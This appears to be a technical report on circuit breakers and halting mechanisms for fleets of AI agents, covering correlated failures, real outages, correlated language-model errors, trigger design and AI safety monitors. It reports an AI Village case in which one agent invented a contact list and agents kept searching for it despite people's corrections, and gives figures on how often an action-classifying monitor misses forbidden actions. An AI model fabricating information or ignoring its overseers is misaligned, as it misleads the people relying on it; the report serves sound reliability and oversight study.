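# Circuit breakers for autonomous systems: halting many agents that act on the same faulty signal

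## What a circuit breaker does, and why many agents are harder to halt than one

A circuit breaker is a device or rule that stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A household breaker cuts the current before a wire overheats. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading when prices fall too far, and programmers build them into software that depends on other software. Firms now face the same design problem with agents, which are programs or machines that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The term has a different meaning in AI research, where it can also refer to a training method from Zou and colleagues (2024) that interrupts harmful representations inside a model.

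Engineers have long experience stopping a single machine. A fleet of agents is harder to stop well, because agents that read the same data can all go wrong at once, and so can the devices meant to halt them.

### The parts of a circuit breaker

A power line illustrates the parts of a circuit breaker system. Lightning or broken equipment can cause a fault, such as a short circuit from the line to the ground, and the very high current that follows can destroy equipment. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a primer from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the chain of equipment that responds. Instruments measure voltage and current. Their readings are the *signal*, the data on which a halt or an agent's decision is based. A protective relay, the *detector*, uses the readings to detect that something is wrong. Engineers set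 the *threshold* at which the relay acts. When the reading crosses the threshold, the relay triggers the breaker, which is the *trip*. The breaker then disconnects the line, which is the *halt*.

The designer has to choose what condition a halt leaves the system in. The *safe state* is the condition in which the halted system does the least harm. A damaged power line is safest de-energized and isolated, but off is not the safe state for an aircraft engine at cruising altitude.

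The last part is the *reset*, the return to work. ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states. Its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports that operators who want the power back commonly re-energize equipment quickly without a thorough diagnosis, so the same wrong trip can happen again.

### From power lines to markets and software

Stock exchanges adopted the term "circuit breaker" after the crash of October 1987. A presidential task force called for trading halts, and the New York Stock Exchange introduced them in 1988 to give traders time to exchange information and reconsider.

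Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) with popularizing the software version. It addresses a problem that arises when one program calls another over a network. If the second program stalls, the first one waits. If many callers wait on the same stalled service, they run out of memory and connections and stall too. This is a *cascade*, a failure in which each unit that stops or errs makes others more likely to do the same.

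Programmers used to respond to a failed call by having the caller try again. In his conference slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard argues against this because faults cluster in time. A fault in a remote service tends to last minutes or even hours, so an immediate retry will very probably fail too, and it adds load while the service is failing. His circuit breaker wraps the risky call and moves between three states. Their names follow electrical usage, in which a closed circuit carries current.

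| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The call goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The call fails at once, without reaching the service | A cooling-off period runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

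Fowler notes that a breaker in a building can reasonably wait for someone to reset it, but software can use a half-open state to test for itself whether the trouble has passed. His teaching example trips after five failures, and one success sets the count back to zero. He also suggests tripping at a certain failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different limits for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* lets a limited number of trial calls through, because a service that is still recovering may fail again under full traffic, and it advises a manual override where recovery times vary a lot. Nygard recommends queueing critical work that arrives while the breaker is open.

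AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, applies the circuit breaker pattern to AI agents. The breaker sits between an agent and each outside tool. In AWS's example, it blocks a tool after 50% errors within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row, and probes it again 30 seconds later. A probe from one agent puts little load on the tool, but if a thousand agents' breakers tripped in the same second and used the same interval, all their probes would arrive together.

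This design halts calls to a tool, but the agent carries on. It also detects only errors and timeouts, so a price feed that promptly returns the wrong price counts as healthy. To stop an agent that acts on wrong data, a firm needs a detector that checks whether the data or the agent's behaviour looks right, which is much easier to get wrong than counting timeouts.

### False trips and missed trips

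A *false trip* is a trip when nothing is wrong that a halt would help. A *missed trip* is the opposite error: the system needed a halt and none came. Power engineers rate their equipment on both. In NERC's vocabulary, *dependability* is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, which matters when there is a fault to clear, and *security* is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. (Security in this sense has nothing to do with intruders.)

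Grid records show roughly how often a mature technology goes wrong. Utilities report "misoperations" to NERC, which include failures to trip, slow trips and unneeded trips. ReliabilityFirst counted 277 in its region in 2016 and 133 in 2024. For the western grid, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts misoperations at 4.3% of operations for the quarter, which WECC considers favourable. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the quarter's misoperations, and failures of the relays themselves caused 11.

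False trips are "by far the leading category" of reported misoperations, according to *NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. WECC nonetheless treats failures to trip as more severe, because the fault then stays on the system longer than the design allows and more distant equipment has to clear it. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case in which protection failed to disconnect a generator from a 345-kilovolt connection during a fault, because of a mistake staff had left behind after earlier work. The failure could have damaged the generator. This ranking of severity is based on individual trips on a grid where other lines and generators can take up the load. There is no reason to expect it to hold when a thousand false trips happen together.

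Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe how utilities alternate between the two errors. After a relay fails to trip, the utility makes its relays more sensitive. Some years later a line trips without good cause, and the engineers lean towards undoing the change, which restarts the cycle. They can't escape the cycle by adjusting only the threshold, because a setting that catches fainter faults will also catch more harmless disturbances.

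Pond and colleagues, two of them from the utility National Grid and one from a relay manufacturer, think modern relays can ease the trade-off because engineers can set them to use more than one reading. One of their schemes lets a sensitive element trip the line only if the voltage has also dropped. Another makes the most sensitive elements wait five to seven cycles of the current, about a tenth of a second on a 60-hertz grid, which slightly slows the response to only the faintest faults. They concede that the second scheme is less dependable than one that acts instantly. A second, different measurement can therefore make the trade-off much milder, though it doesn't remove it.

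### When the detector gives no answer

Sometimes there is no verdict, because the feed goes silent or the machine that oversees the agents crashes. An agent that halts in that case *stops by default*, and one that carries on *runs by default*. Engineers often say "fail closed" and "fail open", but these words conflict with the ones in the table above. Nygard's open breaker blocks every call, while a load balancer, the device that spreads incoming traffic across many servers, "fails open" by letting all the traffic through.

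AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups* describes a related rule for when the detector responds but reports that everything has failed. By default, the load balancer tests each server about every 30 seconds, stops sending it traffic after two failures in a row, and resumes after five successes. If every server in every enabled zone fails at the same time, the load balancer ignores the results and sends traffic to all of them.

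For web traffic this is sensible. When every server has failed its health check, turning visitors away gains nothing, and if they all failed at the same instant, the fault may well lie in the check. For example, according to the same AWS page, health checks that use HTTPS fail any server that supports only TLS 1.3, a recent version of the web's encryption protocol, even if the server is working properly. If a company moved its entire fleet to TLS 1.3 alone at once, every server would be marked unhealthy. The case for running by default is weaker where agents move money, since a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover.

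### One feed and a thousand agents

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents. Of these, 400 pay invoices, 300 order stock and 300 configure servers. All of them read the same anomaly score from one feed. The score is a number from 0 to 1 that rates how unusual the firm's operations look. Each agent halts when the score passes 0.9.

Now suppose the feed sticks at 0. At first the agents work as before and the score looks reassuring. Some weeks later a corrupted supplier file reaches the firm, and the invoice agents begin to pay the wrong accounts while the stock agents order goods that nobody needs. A working feed would have shown 0.97, but this one still shows 0, so no agent halts. NERC notes the same hazard in relays, which generally do not show whether they work until a fault occurs, so a defect can go unnoticed for a long time.

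If the feed sticks at 1 instead, the harm starts at once. All 1,000 agents halt when they next read the score, even though nothing is wrong except the feed. Invoices go unpaid and stock runs low. Some of the 300 server agents stop halfway through a change and leave machines in a state nobody designed.

Both cases are *common-cause failures*, in which several units fail from one shared cause. In the first, the agents act together on a bad signal (the supplier file) and nothing stops them. In the second, a bad signal makes the agents halt together, and the halt causes the damage. The second is also a *correlated halt*, in which many agents halt together because their detectors share a signal, a design or a threshold. Choosing whether agents stop or run by default would help in neither case, because a stuck feed still delivers a number that looks usable.

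The grid limits this exposure by keeping protection local. NERC asks engineers to coordinate relays so that only the protection for the faulted element operates, and to take as little equipment as possible out of service. A broken instrument on one line therefore mostly affects that line. The firm has given up this safeguard by running everything from one score.

Even an accurate score would halt too many agents. If trouble among the invoice agents alone pushes it past 0.9, the other 600 agents stop as well. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer writing in his own name, makes this point about databases in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* He imagines a database that divides customers among three machines by the first letter of their names, and a rush of sign-ups from people called Aaron that overloads the machine for A to H. A breaker in front of the whole database can only cut off all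 three machines or none. If it trips, Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them. If it doesn't, the overloaded machine gets no relief. Circuit breakers, he writes, "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". Microsoft recommends the pattern but gives much the same warning about a single breaker in front of several independent providers, so it and Brooker differ more on how much weight the warning deserves than on the facts.

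An agent cannot correct for this using only the information available to it. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a survey of open problems in the reliability of AI agents, observe that no single agent has a view of the whole system. In the example, an invoice agent that reads 1.0 cannot detect whether it is halting alone or with 999 others. They propose monitoring above the agents, with interrupt signals that can override them, but they list the design of such signals as a research problem and offer no tested solution.

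Correlated halts already happen in practice, and they do not require a false reading. In February 2025, a transmission fault on the eastern North American grid led data centres to cut their own demand by 1.8 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported from a NERC assessment. Each operator may have had good reason to protect its equipment, but the grid still had to absorb the combined drop in demand.

The obvious repairs to the firm's system conflict with each other. To guard against a feed stuck at 0, the firm could make its agents halt whenever the score has not changed for ten minutes. But all 1,000 agents would then also halt on a quiet Sunday night, when the true score barely changes. To guard against a feed stuck at 1, the firm could borrow the load balancer's rule and have agents ignore any alarm that tells the entire fleet to stop. That would disable the halt when the firm most needs it, during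 an intrusion that has reached every agent. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would help with neither stuck value. When the feed works, the lower threshold would catch some trouble earlier, but it would also add false trips, each halting all 1,000 agents.

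## Why many agents make the same mistake at the same time

Many agents can make the same mistake at once because they read the same stuck data feed, run the same model or code, halt at the same threshold, or accept one another's output as fact. A firm needs to know which of these problems it faces because the fixes differ. For example, a second feed protects against a broken one but doesn't help if the agents all misread good data in the same way.

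### Four sources of shared error

In the firm with 1,000 agents, the shared input is the anomaly score. If each agent had its own feed but they all ran on one language model, they could still make the same mistake. For example, an odd but valid invoice format that confused one of the 400 invoice agents would probably confuse them all.

A shared threshold can halt the whole fleet even when every reading is correct. Suppose a firm's 1,000 agents have separate feeds and models but the same limit of 0.9. If heavy but normal business at the end of a quarter lifts every score from 0.85 to 0.91, all 1,000 agents halt.

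Agents can also pass an error to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one of four agents organizing an event, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on different models, so using a variety of models was not enough on its own to stop the error.

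The same report cites a study of a three-step chain in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticizes the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Errors that agents pass to one another take time to spread, which gives people some chance to step in. But a fault in shared inputs or code can stop every unit within seconds.

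### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, the UK lost all automatic processing of flight plans about 20 seconds after one valid plan arrived. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how this happened.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The British software found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for an exit waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that only Eurocontrol's version contained. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

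In the software, the flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The primary system raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, so that no corrupt data would reach air traffic controllers. The backup then took over, received the same flight plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The operator, NATS (En Route), told the review that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures. It gave no protection against an error in the software that both systems shared. That error had stayed hidden through more than 15 million flight plans because none of them contained this combination of waypoints.

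The halt was hard to undo because the plan stayed at the front of a queue until it was successfully processed. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the queue sent the plan again and the system shut down again. This went on for about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers worked out that someone had to move the plan aside by hand. Meanwhile, staff typed in about 60 flight plans an hour, instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review puts the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, so the halt did keep flying safe.

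The review panel asked why the software had not set the one plan aside. The operator answered that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, so stopping was the safest choice. That argument is reasonable for the first shutdown but weaker for the second, because a plan that has just stopped one machine is likely to be at fault when it reaches the next. The manufacturer agreed that, in hindsight, the design should have kept that plan from reaching the backup.

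### The Cloudflare outage of 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites. On 18 November 2025 a large part of its network failed, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file that lists its "features", the traits it uses. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

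At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the file did not specify which database to read, so after the change it also returned duplicate rows from a second one. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200. The software on Cloudflare's servers had a fixed limit of 200 because it reserved memory for the features in advance. It could not handle a larger file, so it crashed and returned errors to visitors.

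The limit acted as an unintended circuit breaker. It was sensible for a single server, at more than three times what the server needed. But every server had the same limit and received the same file, so the margin protected none of them.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The two versions ran different code, but both failed because they depended on the same file. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

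The simultaneous failure also made the cause harder to find. For a while, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and staff first suspected an attack. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, dates the first failures to about 11:30. Cloudflare had most traffic flowing by 14:30, after restoring an earlier version of the file, and everything working by 17:06. Cloudflare has said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

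### The arithmetic of shared error

In both cases, a rare fault hit every unit, even though each unit was very reliable on its own. A short calculation shows why a good record for single agents is weak evidence that the fleet is reliable.

Let N be the number of agents and p the probability that one agent trips falsely in a given hour. Count an agent as 1 if it trips and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of that count is p(1−p). If r is the correlation between any two agents' trips, each pair adds a covariance of rp(1−p). There are N agents and N(N−1) ordered pairs, so the total number of false trips in an hour has the variance

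Np(1−p) + N(N−1)rp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r].

With 1,000 agents and p = 0.001, the average is one false trip an hour, whatever the correlation r is. The standard deviation is about 1 if the agents are independent (r = 0) and about 10 if r = 0.1. Even a correlation this small has a large effect because it adds to the variance once for each ordered pair of agents, and there are almost a million of those pairs.

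The shared part remains however many agents are added. Dividing N by the bracketed term gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same amount of information, which cannot exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, the 1,000 agents carry about as much information as ten independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar result for language-model agents in financial markets, where the agents also change the prices they all read next, so errors can build up over time.

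Reliability engineers often use the simpler *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that affect all units together, and that the rest are independent. If each agent fails with probability p = 0.001 an hour and β = 0.1, a shared cause occurs with probability 0.0001 an hour. All 1,000 agents then fail at once about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. If their failures were fully independent, the probability of all of them failing in the same hour would be 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

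The model is crude, since a real shared cause may hit only some of the units, and the correlation r does not measure how large the joint failures are. In the third row of the table, a shared disturbance arrives every 100 hours and trips each agent with a probability of 10%. The average and standard deviation are nearly the same as in the second row, but the firm would see joint failures of a very different size.

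| How 1,000 agents trip (p = 0.001 an hour) | Average per hour | Standard deviation | Worst event to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | about 1 | About seven agents in one hour, once in a year or so |
| Beta-factor model, β = 0.1 | 1 | about 10 | All 1,000 agents, about every 14 months |
| Disturbances that each trip a tenth of the agents | 1 | about 10 | About 100 agents, about every four days |

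*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of three or more models can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but different rates of total failure, where every model is wrong at once. Chen also tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and the paper is a single-author preprint, but the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.7 to 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A firm that measures only pairwise correlation may therefore underestimate how often all its agents will fail at once.

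### How independent are separately built programs?

One possible remedy is to build the agents separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Software engineers proposed this in the 1970s as *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. The method works only if the versions fail independently.

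In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program from common requirements. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through a million automated tests, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected a model based on independence at the 99% confidence level.

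Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The experiment shows that multiplying the failure rates of separate versions is unjustified without evidence that the versions fail independently, but it does not show that separate versions are useless.

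That evidence is hard to get. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish independence where failures have to be extremely rare, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The firm with 1,000 agents has a milder form of this problem. If a joint trip occurs every 14 months on average, a month-long trial has about a 7% chance of showing one.

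Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Whether it works better now depends on how independent the models' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. For every pair of models, the study considered only the questions both had answered wrongly. If models chose among the wrong options at random, two of them would pick the same one about a third of the time in the first set and 13% of the time in the second.

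| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing models' agreement with random choice can overstate how much of it comes from the models themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong options attract nearly every model, so raw agreement depends partly on how the questions are written. Whether agreement comes from the models or the signal matters for explaining the errors, but less for predicting a halt. If a misleading signal leads every model to the same wrong judgement, the agents halt together in either case.

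Later studies using other measures also found strong correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models. At that level, 30 answers carry as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

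Buying models from several suppliers reduces shared errors only modestly, if at all. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, share more errors. But in Chen's main test, the correlation was only slightly higher within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.46), and the study of small models found no clear difference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did.

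Better models do not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even after accounting for company and architecture. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

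Mixing strong and weak models made the group's judgments more independent. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so adding weaker models can increase independence without improving decisions.

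Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition *model monoculture*. The term covers agents that share a base model, a training history or a prompt, so a firm could buy five different models and still create a monoculture by giving them all the same instructions. They warn that agreement among such agents looks like confirmation when it may be the same error repeated. They cite Kim and colleagues' 60% figure as if it applied to more than 350 models, although it comes from the smaller set of 71. The smaller sample slightly weakens their example but doesn't undermine their point.

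The value of r in a real fleet is uncertain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the failure correlation of agents on one base model as close to 1. That seems too high as a general estimate, because Hossain and colleagues measured 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same model that differed only in their random starting point. Nearly all these studies also gave every model the same question. Invoice agents that each handle a different invoice should therefore show a lower correlation on most days. The high figures are a better guide for a thousand detectors that read one score, because they all receive the same input.

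### When sharing one model is still worth it

Firms share models because a good model makes fewer mistakes than a poor one and a single model is easier to maintain. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet lead to correlated failures that can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgement would.

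Sharing is not always a mistake. Suppose the firm can choose between two designs for its 1,000 agents. In the first, each agent has its own detector, which trips falsely with probability 0.002 an hour, independently of the others. In the second, all the agents share one better detector with a false-trip probability of 0.001 an hour. The first design falsely halts two agents an hour on average, and the second only one. But the second design halts all 1,000 agents at once, about every six weeks on average.

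The choice depends on how much harm a joint halt does. If halting 1,000 agents together does 1,000 times as much harm as halting one, the shared detector is better, because it halves the average harm. It is worse if a joint halt does more than 2,000 times as much harm as a single one. A joint halt of agents that pay invoices might stay below that threshold, since the firm can pay late invoices the next day. A joint halt of server agents might exceed it, because the work of one halted agent can pass to the others only if they are still running.

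A single firm can do this calculation because it bears the losses from both kinds of halt. Separate firms that rent the same model have less reason to, because each benefits from the better model while others bear part of the losses from a joint failure. The firms may not know they share a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the cost of training keeps the number of leading models small, and Reid and colleagues add that no firm can check which models are running the agents it meets on the open internet.

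In hiring, monoculture does less harm than the error rates suggest. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. But Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024), two of the same researchers, had argued that monoculture can still help applicants on average. The employers fill a similar number of jobs either way, and an applicant whom one employer likes will probably have several offers to choose from.

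That consolation depends on the number of jobs being fixed, because when a shared error causes one applicant to be rejected, the job stays open for someone else. Halting a fleet of agents has no such offset, because when all 400 invoice agents stop on the same false signal, no other agent pays the invoices.

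## Choosing what triggers a halt and at what level

The designer has to decide what the detector measures and what reading trips it. When many agents share a signal, this choice affects all of them at once. The firm with 1,000 agents sets a limit of 0.9 on one anomaly score. This design is simple, but other triggers catch faults that it misses, and the 0.9 limit needs a justification.

### What a trigger can measure

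| What the trigger measures | What it catches | How late it trips | What fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level, such as a score above 0.9 | Any fault that pushes the reading past the limit | At the next reading if the fault is sudden, perhaps never if it is slow | A stuck feed, or a change in what is normal |
| A rate of change, such as a rise of 0.3 in ten minutes | Sudden faults, often before the level is dangerous | Within a few readings | Slow drift, a stuck feed, random noise |
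| A count of events in a time window | Repeated faults that are tolerable one at a time | Once enough events have happened | Faults spaced far apart, or a busy day that raises every count |
| A running total of small deviations | Slow, persistent drift | After several readings or many | A wrong idea of what is normal |
| Disagreement between sources | A broken or stuck feed | As soon as the sources diverge | An error that the sources share |
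| Harm already done | Almost any fault, including unforeseen ones | After the damage | Harm that takes weeks to surface |

Thresholds are the easiest triggers to write down. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposed format for machine-readable rules for agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming patients, with detectors that respond when the agent's confidence falls below 0.8, any vital sign is missing or intake takes more than 300 seconds. The confidence threshold doesn't protect against an agent that is confident and wrong.

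The same settings can suit one job and not another. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a monitor for a robot-control model on four tasks. The monitor had a separate time limit for each task, but five other settings were the same for all. In 400 runs without intervention, it caught all 208 failures, but it also fired on 18% of the successful runs, from 3% on one task to 37% on another.

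What counts as normal also changes over time, so a designer may want the limit to follow recent data, but this can disable the trigger. An early version of *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a system that splits an overloaded agent's work between new agents, kept resetting its limit to the 95th percentile of the load readings so far. Under a sustained overload, the limit rose with the load and the trigger never fired. A later version fixed this by setting the limit from the first 20 readings and then freezing it.

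A fixed limit goes out of date when the work changes, so *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in clinical care, remeasures normal behaviour whenever the care pathway, the rules or the acting model changes. Results from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) support remeasuring after a model change. The study trained failure detectors on one language model's actions and tested them on other models doing the same customer-service tasks. The average AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, fell from 0.88 on the original model to 0.79 on the others. The worst pairing scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. A firm that changes its model but keeps its old detector may therefore have little protection.

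The designer of a rate-of-change trigger has to choose the interval over which to measure change. A short interval catches sudden jumps, while a long one catches gradual growth but reacts late. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest supplementing fixed thresholds with trend monitoring when a network of agents may gain new abilities gradually.

The right threshold for a counting rule depends on how often normal work produces the same pattern. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of AI agents, flags any adjudicator that approves 20 missions in a row. If adjudicators normally approve 85% of missions, the chance of 20 straight approvals is 0.85 to the power of 20, or 3.9%, which *AgentCity* uses as the false-alarm rate for a 30-day window. At a normal approval rate of 90%, the chance would be 12%. Both figures understate the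 false-alarm rate for a busy adjudicator because they cover only one set of 20 decisions. An adjudicator that decides 100 cases at the 85% rate has about a 43% chance of at least one run of 20 approvals.

A trigger based on disagreement between feeds would have exposed the firm's stuck feed, because a second feed would have shown 0.97 while the first still showed 0. But the firm could not have known from the disagreement alone which feed was right, so the designer still has to choose whether the agents stop or run by default when the two conflict.

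Harm is the most reliable evidence of a fault, but it is also the last to appear. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages among the actions that an agent cannot reverse. A trigger for these must halt the agent before the action takes effect. *ClinGuard* separates its signals on this basis, checking events such as a failed delivery as they arrive and patterns such as drift in the input data over a longer window. Both kinds of signal can reduce the agents' autonomy, but only a check on the individual event can stop an action already under way.

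### Adding up small deviations

A fault can be too small to cross any sensible limit and still do harm because it persists. Suppose the invoice agents start to overpay slightly, so that the anomaly score sits a little above its usual value every hour. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up such deviations in a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with a trip when S_t exceeds h.

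Here x_t is the deviation of reading t from normal, and k is an allowance that the test subtracts each time. Designers often set k to half the shift they want to catch. Normally x_t averages less than k, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. The "max" stops it from going below zero. Without it, a long quiet spell could push the total far below zero, and a later fault would take longer to detect. When the readings stay high, the total climbs until it passes h.

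Raising h reduces false trips but delays the response to a real fault. The table gives deviations in standard deviations (the usual size of random variation), sets k at 0.5 and assumes the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. The figures come from a standard approximation.

| h | Average time between false trips | Average delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
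| 4 | 340 readings (two weeks, if hourly) | 8 readings |
| 5 | 940 readings (39 days) | 10 readings |
| 6 | 2,600 readings (15 weeks) | 12 readings |

Raising h by one adds about two readings to the delay and makes false trips almost three times less frequent. A plain level trigger with the same false-trip rate as h = 5 would take about 52 readings to catch this shift. The level trigger is better for a sudden jump of five standard deviations, because it nearly always trips on the first reading, while the running total often needs a second. A firm can run both triggers to cover both cases.

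Running totals are harder to use with AI agents because the agents do not act at a steady pace. Some monitors reduce the total as time passes instead of subtracting a fixed amount per reading. Modgil (2026, *Bistable by Construction*) replayed 20 sessions of a coding agent through a monitor of this kind, varying the time between actions. The total had a half-life of 150 seconds. With actions a second apart or less, it crossed its limit in every session and stayed above it. With 150 seconds or more between actions, it never reached the limit.

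Modgil also ran a CUSUM that added 1 for each failed action, subtracted k = 0.1 for every action, and tripped when the total reached 1. One failure raises the total from 0 to 0.9, and another within the next nine actions trips it. The trips were identical at every speed because the test subtracts k per action, however long the action takes. The paper is a single-author preprint on sessions from one agent, but its main result follows from the arithmetic of fading totals. In a fleet of fast and slow agents, one clock-based setting could halt the fast ones constantly and leave the slow ones unprotected.

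### What to measure in AI agents

Call rates and spending are easy to measure. A limit on calls per minute catches an agent stuck in a loop within about a minute, but not an agent that deletes a database with a single call. A spending limit caps the loss without preventing it. The fleet also needs its own spending limit, because 1,000 agents that each stay just under a daily limit of $500 can together lose almost $500,000 in a day.

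Failed actions are a sign of broken tools or a confused agent, and a breaker that counts them can trip within a few actions. It does not detect harmful actions that succeed, such as a payment to the wrong account.

A firm can have another model judge whether an agent's action is right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for the company's coding agent. A classifier model checks each risky command against the user's request before the command runs. Every such command first goes through a fast filter, which Anthropic told to err towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the commands that the filter flags.

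The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The false-positive rate is fairly reliable because it comes from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions and could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified an earlier user statement as permission.

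The classifier makes mistakes far more often on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary, reports a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets lay close together. The system failed to block 81% of forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. Some of the forbidden actions it missed never reached the classifier, because the product allows certain kinds of action without review.

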